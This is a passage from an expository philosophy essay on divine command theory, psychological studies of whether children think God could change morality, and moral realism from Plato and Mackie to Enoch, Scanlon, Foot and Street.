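Adams limits his theory to obligation, so God can still have moral reasons for his commands, based on what is good. Morton, in *A Defense of Global Theological Voluntarism*, argues that this helps less than most philosophers think. Nobody can act on a reason that exists only as a result of that very act. So if having an obligation is the same as having decisive reason to do something, and God's commands explain all obligations, then God cannot already have decisive reason to create the most basic ones. God's goodness can influence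 what he commands but cannot fully determine it. In Morton's example, God requires people in Morton's financial position to give 8% of their income to charity, but could have required 8.2% without being any less good.

Morton thinks philosophers who make *all* moral facts depend on God, including facts about goodness, are in the same position. They can say that God has non-moral reasons, such as the beauty of a world or what he wants, and that these influence his commands without fully determining them.

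Adams can escape Morton's argument by denying that obligations are decisive reasons, since for him an obligation requires a demand from someone. God could then have decisive reason to forbid torture before torture violated any obligation. But presumably people would also have decisive reason not to torture, whether or not God forbade it. Wielenberg's example of the promise to his wife suggests that having such a reason is enough for an obligation.

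### God as the standard of goodness

A critic may also worry that if God's commands create obligations, anything could be obligatory. Quinn, Alston and Adams all give some form of the usual reply, that God is just and loving by nature. On this view, he could not command people to torture a child to death, so they could never be obligated to obey such a command.

This reply explains why God's commands could not have been very different, but does not by itself show that he has reasons for them. Thibodeau imagines Asura, a deity who is all-powerful, all-knowing and hateful by nature. Asura could not command kindness, just as God could not command cruelty. Yet Asura's orders to torture infants would still be arbitrary, because nothing counts in favour of them. A defender has to explain what makes God's nature better than Asura's. The explanation cannot appeal to God's commands, because Asura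 also follows his own commands.

If God is good because he meets a standard of goodness, then that standard doesn't depend on him. Alston answered that God himself is the standard. Until 1960, a metal bar near Paris was the international standard for the metre. A table was a metre long if it matched the bar, and it made no sense to look for a further standard that the bar had to meet. Similarly, Alston proposed that a person is good to the extent that he or she resembles God. Plato had explained goodness by a general Form. Alston pointed out that every explanation of goodness has to stop somewhere, and he saw nothing arbitrary about stopping at an individual instead.

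A difficulty with the comparison is that a bar of a different length would have served just as well, since people agreed on which one to use. If God is the standard merely because he is the individual he is, it is unclear why Asura could not be the standard in a world he ruled. Adams therefore also requires the standard to be loving and wise, and generally the best candidate for what people have in mind when they talk about goodness.

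This seems to assume that love and wisdom are already good. Adams can answer that people use these qualities to find the standard, just as they used the look and taste of water to find out which substance it was, though the look and taste did not make it H2O. Similarly, our conviction that love is good may help us identify God as the Good without being what makes him good.

Morriston (2009), in *What if God commanded something terrible?*, objects by applying Socrates' question to God's character instead of his commands. He asks whether God is good because he is compassionate, just and merciful, or whether these qualities are good because God has them. Morriston finds it more natural to say that the qualities make God good, because it is hard to see why compassion would be less good if no supremely compassionate God existed. But then the qualities are the standard of goodness, and God has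 to meet it like everyone else.

Morriston also distinguishes two meanings of "God is the Good." If the individual who is God is the Good, then calling God good means only that he is identical to himself, which does not rule out his commanding something terrible. If God's *nature* is the Good, then the qualities that make up that nature seem to explain goodness by themselves. Some theologians avoid the choice by holding that God is identical to his nature, a doctrine called divine simplicity. Morriston doubts that this makes sense, but leaves the question to others.

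Alston is right that an atheist who says compassion is good in itself also has to stop explaining at some point, so it is no objection to Alston that he stops at God. The comparison with water helps him and Adams less. Nobody thinks there would still be water if there were no H2O, but many people, including many believers, think compassion would still be good if there were no God.

### If God commanded cruelty

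Morriston asks what would follow if God commanded people to sacrifice randomly chosen ten-year-olds every year in a painful ritual. Divine command theory seems to imply that people would be morally obligated to obey.

Defenders who think God could not give such a command sometimes reply that "if God commanded the sacrifice, it would be obligatory" is only trivially true, so they can accept it without admitting anything bad about their theory. On the standard theory of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were true, B would be true" means roughly that B is true in the possible situations most like ours in which A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such situations, and the statement counts as true whatever B is. If God could not command the sacrifice, then "if God commanded the sacrifice, it would be wrong" is also true.

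This reply makes all statements about impossible situations equally uninformative. Yet "if there were a largest prime number, the list of primes would come to an end" seems true, while "if there were a largest prime number, it would be Tuesday" seems false. Morriston agrees that many statements of this kind are more than trivially true. The reply would also make the first premise of Craig's moral argument trivially true, since Craig thinks that God exists necessarily.

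Morriston then restates the objection without any such statement:

1. According to divine command theory, whatever God commands is obligatory.
2. God could command the sacrifice.
3. So if divine command theory is true, the sacrifice could be obligatory.
4. The sacrifice could not be obligatory.
5. So divine command theory is false.

Anyone who says that God is good by nature will reject premise 2. Morriston replies that God is supposed to be omnipotent. If God cannot choose to command the sacrifice, we can conceive of a more powerful being who can do everything God can do and can also choose to command it. Morriston admits that a believer could say that God has only as much power as perfect goodness allows, and that this may still be the best possible combination of qualities. A believer can also reply that a being we can conceive of need not be possible. If God exists necessarily and there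 can be only one omnipotent being, the more powerful being could not exist.

Rejecting premise 2 is harder for believers who emphasise that God is mysterious. If God's reasons may be beyond human understanding, nobody can be sure that he could never have a good reason to command the sacrifice. Some of these believers accept that the sacrifice would then be obligatory, which means rejecting premise 4. This keeps divine command theory intact, but they can then no longer use what a terrible command requires to tell whether it came from God or from a delusion. Immanuel Kant thought that Abraham should have judged the command by what it required, because he could be certain that he ought not to kill his son but not that the voice was God's.

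In *Divine Command Metaethics* (1979), Adams recalls that, in his first theory, believers used "wrong" both to mean "contrary to God's commands" and to express opposition to an act. He saw that these two uses could conflict if God commanded something believers could not support. His later theory handles the problem by counting only the commands of a loving God. If God commanded the sacrifice, he would not be loving, so refusing would not be wrong.

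Morriston points out that in that situation nobody would do wrong by *carrying out* the sacrifice either. Sacrificing a child would not be contrary to a loving God's commands if there were no loving God, or if a loving God existed but said nothing about it. Adams accepts that on his theory cruelty is not wrong in every possible situation. He suggests that people in the actual world can still condemn it, since the God who exists disapproves of cruelty in every possible situation. That gives us a reason to dislike the imagined cruelty, but the people who commit it would still be doing nothing wrong.

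The psychopaths discussed in the previous section raise the same worry about missing commands. *The Psychopath Challenge to Divine Command Theory* (Wielenberg 2023) uses them against Adams, Evans and Craig. Psychopaths exist, so nobody can answer the worry by saying that they are impossible.

Adams also said that his theory is false if God does not exist, and that cruelty would still be wrong. Morriston takes this to mean that Adams would then look for a better theory of wrongness. That does not help answer the original objection, which is about what would be wrong if Adams's theory were true but God were cruel or silent.

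Richard Davis and Paul Franks defend the theory by appealing to theistic activism, the view that nothing at all would exist without God. They argue that someone who accepts this can consistently say that people would have *no* obligation to obey if God, impossibly, commanded something terrible. Morriston replies that theistic activism has less dramatic consequences than they claim, according to the abstract reproduced in exapologist's *Morriston's Important New Paper on Divine Command Theory*. Callahan (2021) takes a different approach in *Could God Love Cruelty?*, arguing that there are logical limits on what could count as a moral system, so even a God whose will fixes every moral fact could not have willed just anything. If these limits are strict enough to exclude cruelty, they rule out some horrible moralities without relying on God's goodness.

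### Thibodeau's argument from omnipotence

Thibodeau has also argued that it would not matter if God could never command anything horrible. According to divine command theory, God can make an act obligatory by commanding it. Thibodeau calls this ability moral grounding power. An omnipotent being has every power there is, so any omnipotent being would have this one. But there could be an omnipotent being who is not good, such as Asura, and who commands people to torture children. Torturing children would then be obligatory.

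A defender could deny that an omnipotent being must have moral grounding power. Thibodeau had anticipated this reply in Secular Frontier's *What Explains God's Moral Grounding Power?* (2015). He argued that defenders must explain why God has the power, and that omnipotence alone cannot explain it because an omnipotent being might be evil. If they instead say that God has it because he is good, they must explain how goodness gives anyone the power to create obligations.

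Flannagan (2022), in *Why the Horrendous Deeds Objection Is Still a Bad Argument*, answers this objection by arguing that obligations consist in God's commands, and nobody else can perform God's actions, so nobody else can have the power. Thibodeau objects that this doesn't follow. Only Maria can sign Maria's name, and her signature makes her lease binding, but other people's signatures make their leases binding too.

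A speaker at AAP (2026), the conference of the Australasian Association of Philosophy, defended Flannagan's side in July, arguing that Thibodeau mistakes an identity for a causal power. If God's commands produced obligations the way fire produces smoke, another being might be able to produce them too. But if being obligatory is the same property as being commanded by God, there is no power to transfer. Similarly, if water is H2O, no amount of power could make a liquid with a different chemical make-up count as water.

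This reply answers the argument as Thibodeau states it. Anyone who accepts the identity should say that Asura's subjects have no obligation to torture anyone. The reply also exposes a weak point in Thibodeau's premises, since believers who think that God exists in every possible situation need not accept that Asura is possible. But it cannot show that the identity claim is true. It leaves open why obligation should be the same as being commanded by God rather than by Asura. The natural answer is that God is good, which brings back the question of what makes him good.

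### What people think God could change

Philosophers on both sides rely on the conviction that some acts would be wrong no matter who commanded them. Psychologists have tried to find out how common this conviction is.

In a 1966 study, the psychologist Georges Tamarin gave 1,066 Israeli pupils aged 8 to 14 the biblical story in which Joshua's army kills the inhabitants of Jericho and other cities, and asked whether Joshua and the Israelites had acted rightly. Another 168 pupils, all from one school in Tel Aviv, read about a General Lin in ancient China whose war-god had commanded him to kill the people of the cities he conquered. *A forgotten critic of Israeli society* (2015), an article in the advocacy outlet Mondoweiss, summarises the results from Tamarin's later book.

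| Judgement | Joshua (1,066 pupils) | General Lin (168 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Total approval | 60% | 7% |
| Partial approval or disapproval | 20% | 18% |
| Total disapproval | 20% | 75% |

Both stories contain a command from a god, so the command alone cannot explain the difference in approval, although people sometimes cite the study as evidence that religion makes children accept atrocities. The stories differ in whose ancestors did the killing, whose god gave the order and what the pupils had learned at school. Approval ranged from about a third in two left-wing kibbutz groups to 95% among boys at one religious school. Tamarin did not ask whether God's command *made* the killing right. Some pupils who criticised Joshua did so for reasons that had little to do with the victims. One girl objected that entering an impure land would make the Israelites impure.

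Nucci and Turiel (1993), in *God's Word, Religious Rules*, asked more directly about God's authority. They interviewed 64 Amish-Mennonite children aged 10 to 16 about four moral rules and seven nonmoral religious rules. They asked 64 Dutch Reform Calvinist children whether God's commands could make a harmful act right, and repeated the basic design with 64 Conservative and 32 Orthodox Jewish children. The children generally thought that moral rules applied to people outside their religion and did not depend on whether God had said anything about them. They justified these rules by appealing to justice and people's welfare. They treated many of the nonmoral religious rules differently.

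Kunzman (2003), in *Religion, Ethics and the Implications for Moral Education*, reviews Nucci's account of this research and gives its four main questions, with stealing as the example. The interviewers asked whether religious authorities could rightly drop the rule against stealing, whether stealing would be wrong for members of a religion without such a rule, whether it would be wrong if God had said nothing about it, and whether it would be right if God had said people should steal. More than 90% of the children thought moral offences were wrong even for people whose religion had no rule against them. About 40% of the Mennonite children's justifications, and 75% of the Jewish children's, concerned the harm or injustice of the acts.

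Kunzman argues that Nucci concluded too much from this. A child who says stealing would be wrong if God had been silent may still think God's word counts when he speaks. Only the last question sets a command against the child's own moral judgement, and the answers to it were mixed. Cathy, aged 10, said that stealing is wrong because it hurts people, but that it would be all right if God said so. Faith, aged 17, was asked whether killing would be all right if God were a different kind of God, and answered, "That changes the whole thing. So, I don't know." For a believer who thinks God is good by nature, Faith's question is about an impossible situation, and philosophers who argue about Morriston's sacrifice face the same difficulty.

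Later findings are mostly consistent with Nucci and Turiel's. In *The Role of Religion in the Domain Theory of Moral Development* (1997), a dissertation on 51 Orthodox Jewish adolescents, most participants thought typical moral rules did not depend on God's word. In a 2018 study, Srinivasan and colleagues found that Hindu and Muslim children denied that parents, priests or gods could change moral norms such as the one against hitting.

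The evidence from adults is less consistent. *Immutable morality* (Reinecke and Horne, 2018) reports two experiments in which people judged whether God could change moral, physical and logical facts. Participants said that not even God could make some wrong acts right, but that he could make physically and logically impossible things happen. *People's (inconsistent) attitudes about foundational moral beliefs* (Reinecke and Horne, 2018) reports that people thought it impossible for basic moral truths to change but also said that God could change them, whatever their own religious views. The two summaries conflict on whether God could change moral truths, so they don't establish what most adults think he could do.

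The fullest results come from *Children Deny that God Could Change Morality* (2023), for which Reinecke and Solomon interviewed 129 American children aged four to nine by video call. In one story, one person thinks it is okay to stomp on someone's foot really hard and another thinks it is not. Each child said whom she agreed with, whether God could make the opposite true, and how sure she was. The researchers combined the last two answers into a score from 1 (very sure that God could not) to 8 (very sure that he could). Other stories were about disputed moral questions, such as stealing food for a hungry person, or physical facts, such as whether germs are smaller than houses.

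On average, children of all ages denied that God could change the widely shared moral rules. The seven-to-nine-year-olds were much less willing to say that God could change these rules than that he could change physical facts, by about one standard deviation. Their average score for physical facts was close to the middle of the scale. The four-to-six-year-olds did not clearly distinguish the three kinds of question, and also denied that God could change physical facts. Their answers therefore show that young children think many things are unchangeable, but not that they regard morality as special.

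A child who says that God couldn't make stomping okay may also mean that he never *would*, because he is good. Reinecke and Solomon think this less likely, partly because the older children, who had presumably heard more about God's goodness, answered questions about the shared moral rules much as the younger ones did. But they did not ask the children to explain their answers, and they suggest that future studies do so.

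If these findings hold up, they count against the claim that "wrong" simply means "contrary to God's commands" when religious people use it, because many religious children apply the word without that meaning. The findings are less of a problem for the view that being wrong and being contrary to a loving God's commands are the same property, since people can use a word competently without knowing what it refers to, as they did with "water" before modern chemistry.

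The findings still have some bearing on that view, because Adams looks for the property that best fits the shared concept of wrongness. If part of the concept is that no authority could make torture right, any property that depends on commands fits less well, unless the commander could not have commanded torture. A defender of Adams can say that a God who is loving by nature meets this condition, but that defense depends largely on whether God's nature can be the standard of goodness.

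None of this research shows what makes anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* points out that showing that a judgement is a moral one does not show that it is true, and criticises Nucci for sometimes writing as if it did. The children in these studies may be right to believe that cruelty is wrong for everyone, whatever God says. But they would give the interviewers the same answers if nothing were wrong in the sense they mean.

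## Platonic Forms and other moral facts independent of minds

If cruelty is wrong whatever God says, as most of the children in those interviews believed, something other than a command makes it wrong. Moral realists say cruelty is wrong as a matter of fact, whatever anyone thinks or wants. Plato gave the most ambitious account of such facts, and critics of realism still often have his version in mind.

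### What the Form of the Good does

For Plato, beautiful things are beautiful because they share in a single Form, Beauty itself, which people grasp with the mind and not the eyes. Good things are likewise good because of the Form of the Good. In Plato's *Republic*, Adeimantus asks Socrates whether the good is knowledge, pleasure or something else. Socrates answers that nobody has a right to state as certain what he does not know, then compares the Good to the sun.

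In *The Republic*, Socrates compares the Good to the sun. The sun lets eyes see and makes living things grow, and the Good makes the other Forms knowable and gives them their being. Socrates adds that the Good is not a being like the others but, in Benjamin Jowett's translation, "far exceeds essence in dignity and power". Glaucon is comically amazed, and Socrates blames him for drawing out the exaggeration. One way to read the comparison is that knowing what something is often requires knowing what a good one would be like. Someone who has no idea what makes a knife good does not really know what a knife is, though the point is less convincing for triangles.

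The Good also moves people. Socrates says every soul pursues the good and does everything for its sake, though most people have only a dim idea of what it is. Many would settle for seeming just, but nobody is satisfied with things that only seem good. Philosophers who see the Good clearly use it as a model for their own lives and for the city. Drabkin's *The Sun*, a study guide to the passage, asks whether understanding is essentially a kind of valuing. If it is, nobody could fully understand the Good and remain indifferent to it.

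If the Good moves everyone who grasps it, Nora has not grasped it, and her full knowledge must cover only ordinary facts, such as what a broken wrist feels like. Her sister can still say that Nora ought to care, even though no amount of thinking about those facts would make her care. But the sister cannot say that Nora would stay indifferent even if she knew everything, because knowing the Good would make her care.

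Seeing the Good also might not make Nora care about strangers in particular. In the *Republic*, philosophers who have seen the Good and love it would still prefer to go on contemplating it, and the founders of the city have to compel them to go back and govern. Socrates expects them to agree once they hear the argument that the demand is just, because they are just people.

### Aristotle's objection

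Aristotle, who studied with Plato for about twenty years, rejected the Form of the Good. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he argues that "good" applies to too many kinds of thing to name a single Form. A good time is the right moment, for example, and a good quantity is the right amount. He adds that being eternal would not make the Form any better, just as something that stays white for years is no whiter than something that stays white for a day.

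Aristotle's best-known objection is that even if a separate Good exists, nobody can do it or possess it, and ethics is about goods that people can achieve. A Platonist may answer that knowing the Good would still help people recognise the goods within their reach. Aristotle replies that no craft works this way. He cannot see how seeing the Good itself would make a weaver or a carpenter better at his job. He adds that a doctor studies the health of human beings, or really of the patient in front of him, rather than health in the abstract.

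Aristotle's objection does not rule out that the Form exists and makes things good. The Form could explain why things are good even if people can act well without knowing about it, just as chemistry explains why bread nourishes people, though bakers managed without it for thousands of years. But the objection does matter for a theory on which the Form is supposed to guide action. If Nora asks why she should cross the road, her sister can describe the man's wrist and how much it hurts. Nora learns nothing more about what to do if her sister adds that relieving his pain shares in the Form of the Good.

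### Mackie's argument from queerness

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie presented his "argument from queerness", in which "queer" means strange. He thought Plato's Form of the Good gave a vivid picture of what an objective value would have to be like. Anyone who knew the Good would know what to pursue and would have an overriding motive to pursue it, whatever desires they happened to have, because the Good would have "to-be-pursuedness" built into it.

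The metaphysical part of the argument is that nothing else we know of is like this. Ordinary facts seem to bear on what people should do only in combination with what they want. For example, Oslo is north of Rome, and this matters to a traveller who wants to get to Oslo. A fact that required every traveller to go north, wherever she wanted to go, would be very different. Mackie was equally puzzled by the connection between moral and ordinary features. People say that an act is wrong *because* it is cruel, but he asked what in the world this "because" refers to. He did not think cruelty logically entails wrongness, yet the two are supposed to do more than occur together.

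The epistemological part concerns how anyone could know about such values. Mackie argued that perception, introspection and hypothesis testing would not reveal them, so people would need a special faculty of moral intuition, unlike all their other ways of knowing things. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Is Morality Given?* (2008) presents the problem in a dialogue between two invented characters, neither of whom represents Yudkowsky's position. Subhan asks how anyone could detect the difference between a universe in which murder is wrong and one in which it is right. Obert replies that murder seems wrong to him just as the sky seems blue, and asks not to have to explain how he sees it.

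Mackie found it incredible that something could be independent of minds and also, by its nature, motivate people to pursue it. He objected to the combination, since ordinary things can have either property alone: the location of Oslo is independent of anyone's mind but doesn't by itself motivate anyone to go there, and hunger motivates people to eat but depends on their feeling it.

This pull could be a motive, so that anyone who knows the moral facts is moved by them, or a reason, so that the facts count in favour of acting whether or not they move anyone. Realists can give up the built-in motive. Philosophers disagree about whether even sincere moral judgements necessarily motivate people. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, surveyed philosophers in 2020, and its *Survey Results* show that 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism about moral motivation, roughly the view that they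 do, while 39% favoured externalism, which denies it. Nora's sister does not need the motive either, since she claims that Nora ought to care even though nothing moves her to. But her claim does require a reason that applies to Nora whatever Nora wants, and Mackie thought such a reason was strange too.

Mackie admitted that the best reply to his argument was to find other things that are equally strange but nobody wants to give up, such as numbers or necessary truths. Reasons for belief are a good example, because someone who sees wet pavements and dripping umbrellas has a reason to believe that it has rained, whether or not she wants to believe it. Mackie's own argument is meant to give readers such a reason. A defender of Mackie can answer that beliefs have a standard of their own because they aim at truth, while desires do not obviously aim at anything similar. Mackie concluded that moral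 judgements claim an authority that nothing has, a view known as error theory.

### Moral facts as a basic part of reality

Realism has nevertheless recovered. Smith describes it as the dominant view in metaethics since the end of the twentieth century, and lists T. M. Scanlon, Derek Parfit and David Enoch among its defenders. These philosophers and others have kept different parts of Plato's theory.

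Robust non-naturalists keep the most. Enoch, an Israeli philosopher, argued in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) that there are moral facts which do not depend on anyone's responses and are not reducible to facts of any other kind. His main argument starts from deliberation. Suppose a student is deciding whether to become a lawyer or a philosopher. She is not merely picking, as she might pick one of two identical cereal boxes. She is trying to find the right answer, and so she has to assume there is one. Enoch then compares moral facts with the entities that physicists posit:

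1. Physicists are justified in believing in electrons because they cannot explain their observations without them.
2. More generally, people are justified in believing in whatever is indispensable to a project that they cannot rationally give up.
3. Deliberation is such a project.
4. Irreducible facts about what people have reason to do are indispensable to deliberation.
5. So people are justified in believing in such facts.

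Critics can object to step 4 that the student needs only a fact about what she would want after careful thought. They can also object to step 2 that people might deliberate in exactly the same way even if there were no right answers to find, whereas it would be hard to explain why theories about electrons predict so well if electrons did not exist. Enoch defended the book against four critics in *In defense of Taking Morality Seriously* (2014).

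Erik Wielenberg, who argued that divine commands are unnecessary for obligation, defends a similar view in *Robust Ethics* (2014). He holds that the most basic moral truths are necessary and have no further explanation. He answers Mackie's question about "because" by saying that an act's ordinary features literally make it wrong, much as a cause produces its effect. He adds that believers in God cannot fairly object to unexplained moral truths, since they also hold that some facts, such as God's existence, have no further explanation.

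William Lane Craig, debating Wielenberg, asked how moral properties "know" which situations to attach to. In *Groundless Morals*, a summary of his chapter on the debate, Michael Huemer replies that things do not need to know anything to obey necessary truths. Yellow things are always coloured, for example, and nobody finds this puzzling. Huemer is closer to Plato than Wielenberg is. He believes in universals (features that many things can share, such as yellowness), and he thinks that pain is bad because of a relation between painfulness and badness. He does not count "weirdness" as an objection, and he thinks Wielenberg conceded too much by admitting that secular realism faces difficult questions.

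The comparison with colour is less helpful than Huemer suggests. Being yellow is a way of being coloured, so anyone who denies that yellow things are coloured has misunderstood one of the words. But someone can understand "pain" and "bad" and still ask whether pain is always bad. Huemer needs moral truths that are necessary but do not follow from the meanings of words, and Mackie doubted that there are any.

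If robust non-naturalism is true, it is a basic fact that the man's pain is bad, and this gives Nora a reason to help whatever she feels about it. That is what her sister wants, though the facts need not motivate Nora to help. An atheist can therefore apply Wielenberg's argument about the tortured baby to a stranger's pain.

### Moral truths without special entities

Parfit and Scanlon agree that Nora has a reason to help regardless of what she wants, but they deny that this requires adding anything strange to the universe. Critics sometimes call them quietists because they refuse to answer some metaphysical questions about morality. Joel Carini, in *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality*, places Parfit among the robust non-naturalists. Parfit did think that moral truths are irreducible and as objective as those of mathematics, but in *On What Matters* (2011) he denied that they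 require anything to exist in the way that rocks or stars do. There are infinitely many prime numbers, he would say, but it doesn't follow that a region of reality contains them.

In *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014), Scanlon describes a reason as a relation between a fact, a person, her circumstances, and an action or attitude. The fact that a stranger is in pain may be a reason for Nora, who is standing nearby, to help him. Such a claim can depend on ordinary facts, since Nora has no such reason if the man is only acting in a film. But Scanlon thinks every such claim also depends on a purely normative truth, such as that *if* someone is in pain, this is a reason for a person nearby to help. That truth does not depend on what happens in the world, so no experiment could discover it.

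Scanlon says that people should find out whether a claim about reasons is true by thinking carefully about reasons, just as they find out whether a mathematical statement is true by doing mathematics. In his view, each subject has its own standards, and no further question remains about whether its truths are "really out there", provided they do not conflict with those of other subjects. He rejects witchcraft because claims about witches have consequences for what happens in the world, and these conflict with science.

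Enoch and other critics reply that this makes it too easy for a claim to be true. A community might talk about "schmeasons", which are just like reasons except that a stranger's pain is never a schmeason to help him. The community's claims are consistent and do not conflict with science, so if meeting a subject's own standards is enough for truth, their claims are as true as ours. Nora can admit that she has a reason to help and add that she has no schmeason to. Scanlon can answer that schmeasons are irrelevant because the question of what to do is about reasons. But the community uses schmeasons to decide what to do, and we need an explanation of why that is a mistake. A robust non-naturalist can say that reality contains reasons but not schmeasons. It is hard to see what Scanlon can say beyond insisting that the man's pain really does count in favour of helping him.

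Quietists can fairly reply that robust non-naturalists are no better off, because someone can also ask why existing facts should matter more than imaginary ones. Both groups hold that everyone has reasons to care about other people's good. Smith says people need only be sensitive to these reasons.

### Moral facts as natural facts

Naturalists treat moral facts as facts about things the sciences can study, such as human needs and interests, rather than as facts of a special kind. They therefore don't need a special faculty of intuition to explain how we know them.

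The American philosopher Richard Boyd held that goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life, together with the conditions that help maintain them. He thought people can investigate goodness much as doctors investigate health. His colleague Nicholas Sturgeon argued that moral facts also explain things, which Gilbert Harman had denied in 1977. Harman said that if someone sees children set fire to a cat and thinks it is wrong, her upbringing is enough to explain her thought, whether or not it is true. Sturgeon replied that Hitler's moral depravity helps explain what he did, and that he would not have done it if he had not been depraved. Carini compares this explanatory role with that of acidity in chemistry.

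Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is morally right is what would be rational if the interests of everyone affected counted equally. He thought this helps explain social change, because a society that ignores a group's interests tends to produce discontent, which may in time force the society to consider those interests.

G. E. Moore had argued in 1903 that no such theory could be correct. Whatever natural property someone proposes, such as satisfying human needs, it makes sense to ask whether things with that property are good, so he concluded that goodness must be something else. Naturalists answer that it once made sense to ask whether water was H2O, even though water is H2O. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons posed a more troublesome case, a planet whose inhabitants use "good" to guide their choices, as we do, but whose use of the word tracks a different property. We would seem to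 disagree with these people about what is good, but on Boyd's theory we and they would be talking about different things.

If Boyd or Railton is right, it may be true that Nora morally ought to help the man, because helping would serve his needs and be only a small burden to her. But both philosophers allow that someone may know this and not care. Railton accepted that such a person may have no reason to do what morality requires, if nothing she wants or would want on reflection gives her one. On this view, moral standards apply to Nora much as a fire code applies to a building owner who has no interest in safety. If Nora is such a person, her sister can truthfully criticise her but cannot truthfully say that she is ignoring a reason.

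The British philosopher Philippa Foot held a similar view early in her career. In 1972 she compared morality to etiquette. The rule that an invitation written in the third person should be answered in the third person applies even to people who think it silly, but it does not follow that they have any reason to obey it. Foot later changed her mind, and in *Natural Goodness* (2001) she argued that we judge human beings much as we judge other living things. An oak with shallow roots is defective because oaks need deep roots to stand, and so is a wolf that eats with the pack but does not join the hunt. People need to be able to rely on each other's help, so someone who does not care about others is defective as a human being. Foot also thought that recognising such needs is part of being rational, in which case Nora does have a reason to help.

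John McDowell suggested a problem for this kind of argument. In his example, a wolf acquires the ability to reason. It learns that wolves need to hunt together and asks why *it* should bother, since it could lie in the shade and eat what the others catch. Facts about what wolves need do not answer this question. Nora can similarly grant that human beings depend on each other and ask why that should matter to her. Foot would say that someone who asks this is already reasoning badly, but she would need to support that claim with something other than facts about the species.

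| View | What makes it true that Nora ought to care | Whether Nora has a reason to care | What it gives up from Plato |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plato | The Form of the Good | Yes, and seeing the Good would move her | Nothing |
| Enoch and Wielenberg | A basic moral fact | Yes, whatever she wants | The built-in motive |
| Parfit and Scanlon | A truth about reasons that requires no special entity | Yes, whatever she wants | The built-in motive and the separate entity |
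| Boyd and Railton | Facts about people's needs and interests | Only if it connects with something she wants or would want | The built-in motive, the separate entity and the reason for everyone |
| Foot in 2001 | Facts about what human beings need to live well | Yes, as part of being rational | The built-in motive and the separate entity |

### Street's evolutionary dilemma

Even if some moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks, people might have no way of discovering them. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), the American philosopher Sharon Street starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Nearly everyone thinks they should look after their own children and return favours, and ancestors inclined to do these things left more descendants. Charles Darwin remarked that if people had grown up under the same conditions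 as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Street argues that realists can explain how this influence is related to the moral truth in only two ways, and that neither is acceptable.

If there is no relation between natural selection and moral truths independent of minds, then selection pushed human values in directions that had nothing to do with those truths. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by extraordinary luck.

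Realists may instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths. Street replies that a simpler explanation does not need moral truths. Parents who believe they should feed their children are more likely to have grandchildren, whether or not the belief is true. Seeing predators is different, because believing that a lion is nearby helps people survive precisely when one is nearby.

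In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Subhan gives a cruder version of the argument. He says it would be a remarkable coincidence if love were good and happiness better than pain under a morality that had nothing to do with human beings. Obert suggests that people might have evolved in harmony with morality by luck, but soon admits that this is not very plausible.

Enoch replies that if survival is at least somewhat good, no luck is needed for human values to be roughly right. Selection led people to value things that help them and their relatives survive, and if survival is good, many of those things are good too, even though nobody's ancestors detected any moral truths. Street objects that this assumes survival is good, which is the kind of belief she is questioning. Enoch can answer that people also rely on their eyes when they explain why human eyesight is reliable. The cases are not quite the same,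 since the explanation of eyesight refers to the things people see, while the explanation of why people value survival does not refer to its being good. Enoch's reply shows that a realist can consistently believe that people have moral knowledge, but it gives little help to someone who already doubts it.

Huemer denies that moral beliefs are mainly adaptations. He points out that societies in different parts of the world have moved consistently towards broadly liberal values. He thinks this looks more like progress in other subjects, and that moral beliefs are by-products of general intelligence. However, trade, schooling and the influence of powerful countries could also have produced this convergence, and intelligent people still have to reason from some starting point. Huemer's reply works best for beliefs that selection does not explain well, which may include concern for distant strangers.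 If so, it would help Nora's sister more than it would help a parent who thinks his own children matter most.

Street's dilemma causes less trouble for Boyd and Railton. If goodness consists in meeting human needs, it is easy to see how noticing what is good could have helped people survive.

### The stone tablet

Someone who accepts that moral facts do not depend on what anyone values may also wonder what to do if those facts turn out to be horrible. In *The Moral Void* (2008), Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, asks readers who believe in a morality beyond human beings to imagine it written on a stone tablet in the fabric of the universe. They read the tablet, and it says "Pain Is Good". Yudkowsky asks why they should listen. He also asks what they would have wanted the tablet to say, and suggests that they might just do that.

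Yudkowsky suggests finding out what people care about for its own sake by asking whether they would still care about it if they thought morality didn't require it. Most people would drag a child off a railway track even if they thought nothing morally justified doing so. But someone who was trying to have as many descendants as possible only because she thought morality required it would lose interest if she stopped believing this. Yudkowsky suspects that most theories that locate morality in some feature of the universe are like the second case.

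In the dialogue, Subhan presents this as an extension of the Euthyphro dilemma. People can ask why they should obey a morality written into the universe, just as they can ask why they should obey God. Obeying it is their own decision, so Subhan concludes that morality comes down to their preferences. Obert answers that this does not follow. He decides whether to be moral, but he does not decide what morality requires. If someone gave him a pill that made him want to murder people, murder would still be wrong. Obert is right. Accountants also decide whether to add up the figures correctly, but that decision does not change the correct total.

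Realists have a more direct answer to the tablet. Huemer says that pain is necessarily bad, just as 2 is necessarily less than 3. A tablet inscribed "3 is less than 2" would be wrong even if it were embedded in the universe. If moral truths are also necessary, someone who reads "Pain Is Good" on the tablet should conclude that it is mistaken.

This is like the believer's reply that God could not command people to sacrifice children, but the realist has one advantage. The believer has to explain why God, who is supposed to be omnipotent, could not give that command, while the realist can compare moral facts to arithmetic, which nobody is supposed to have the power to change.

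But knowing that moral truths are necessary is not enough to know which moral claims are true. Mathematicians do not know whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, it could not have been false, but it still makes sense to ask what would follow if somebody found a counterexample. Similarly, a realist who thinks that moral truth does not depend on human opinion seemingly must admit that people could be wrong to think pain is bad. If they are wrong, pain has always been good, and necessarily so. The tablet question then becomes what someone should do if she *learned* that pain is good.

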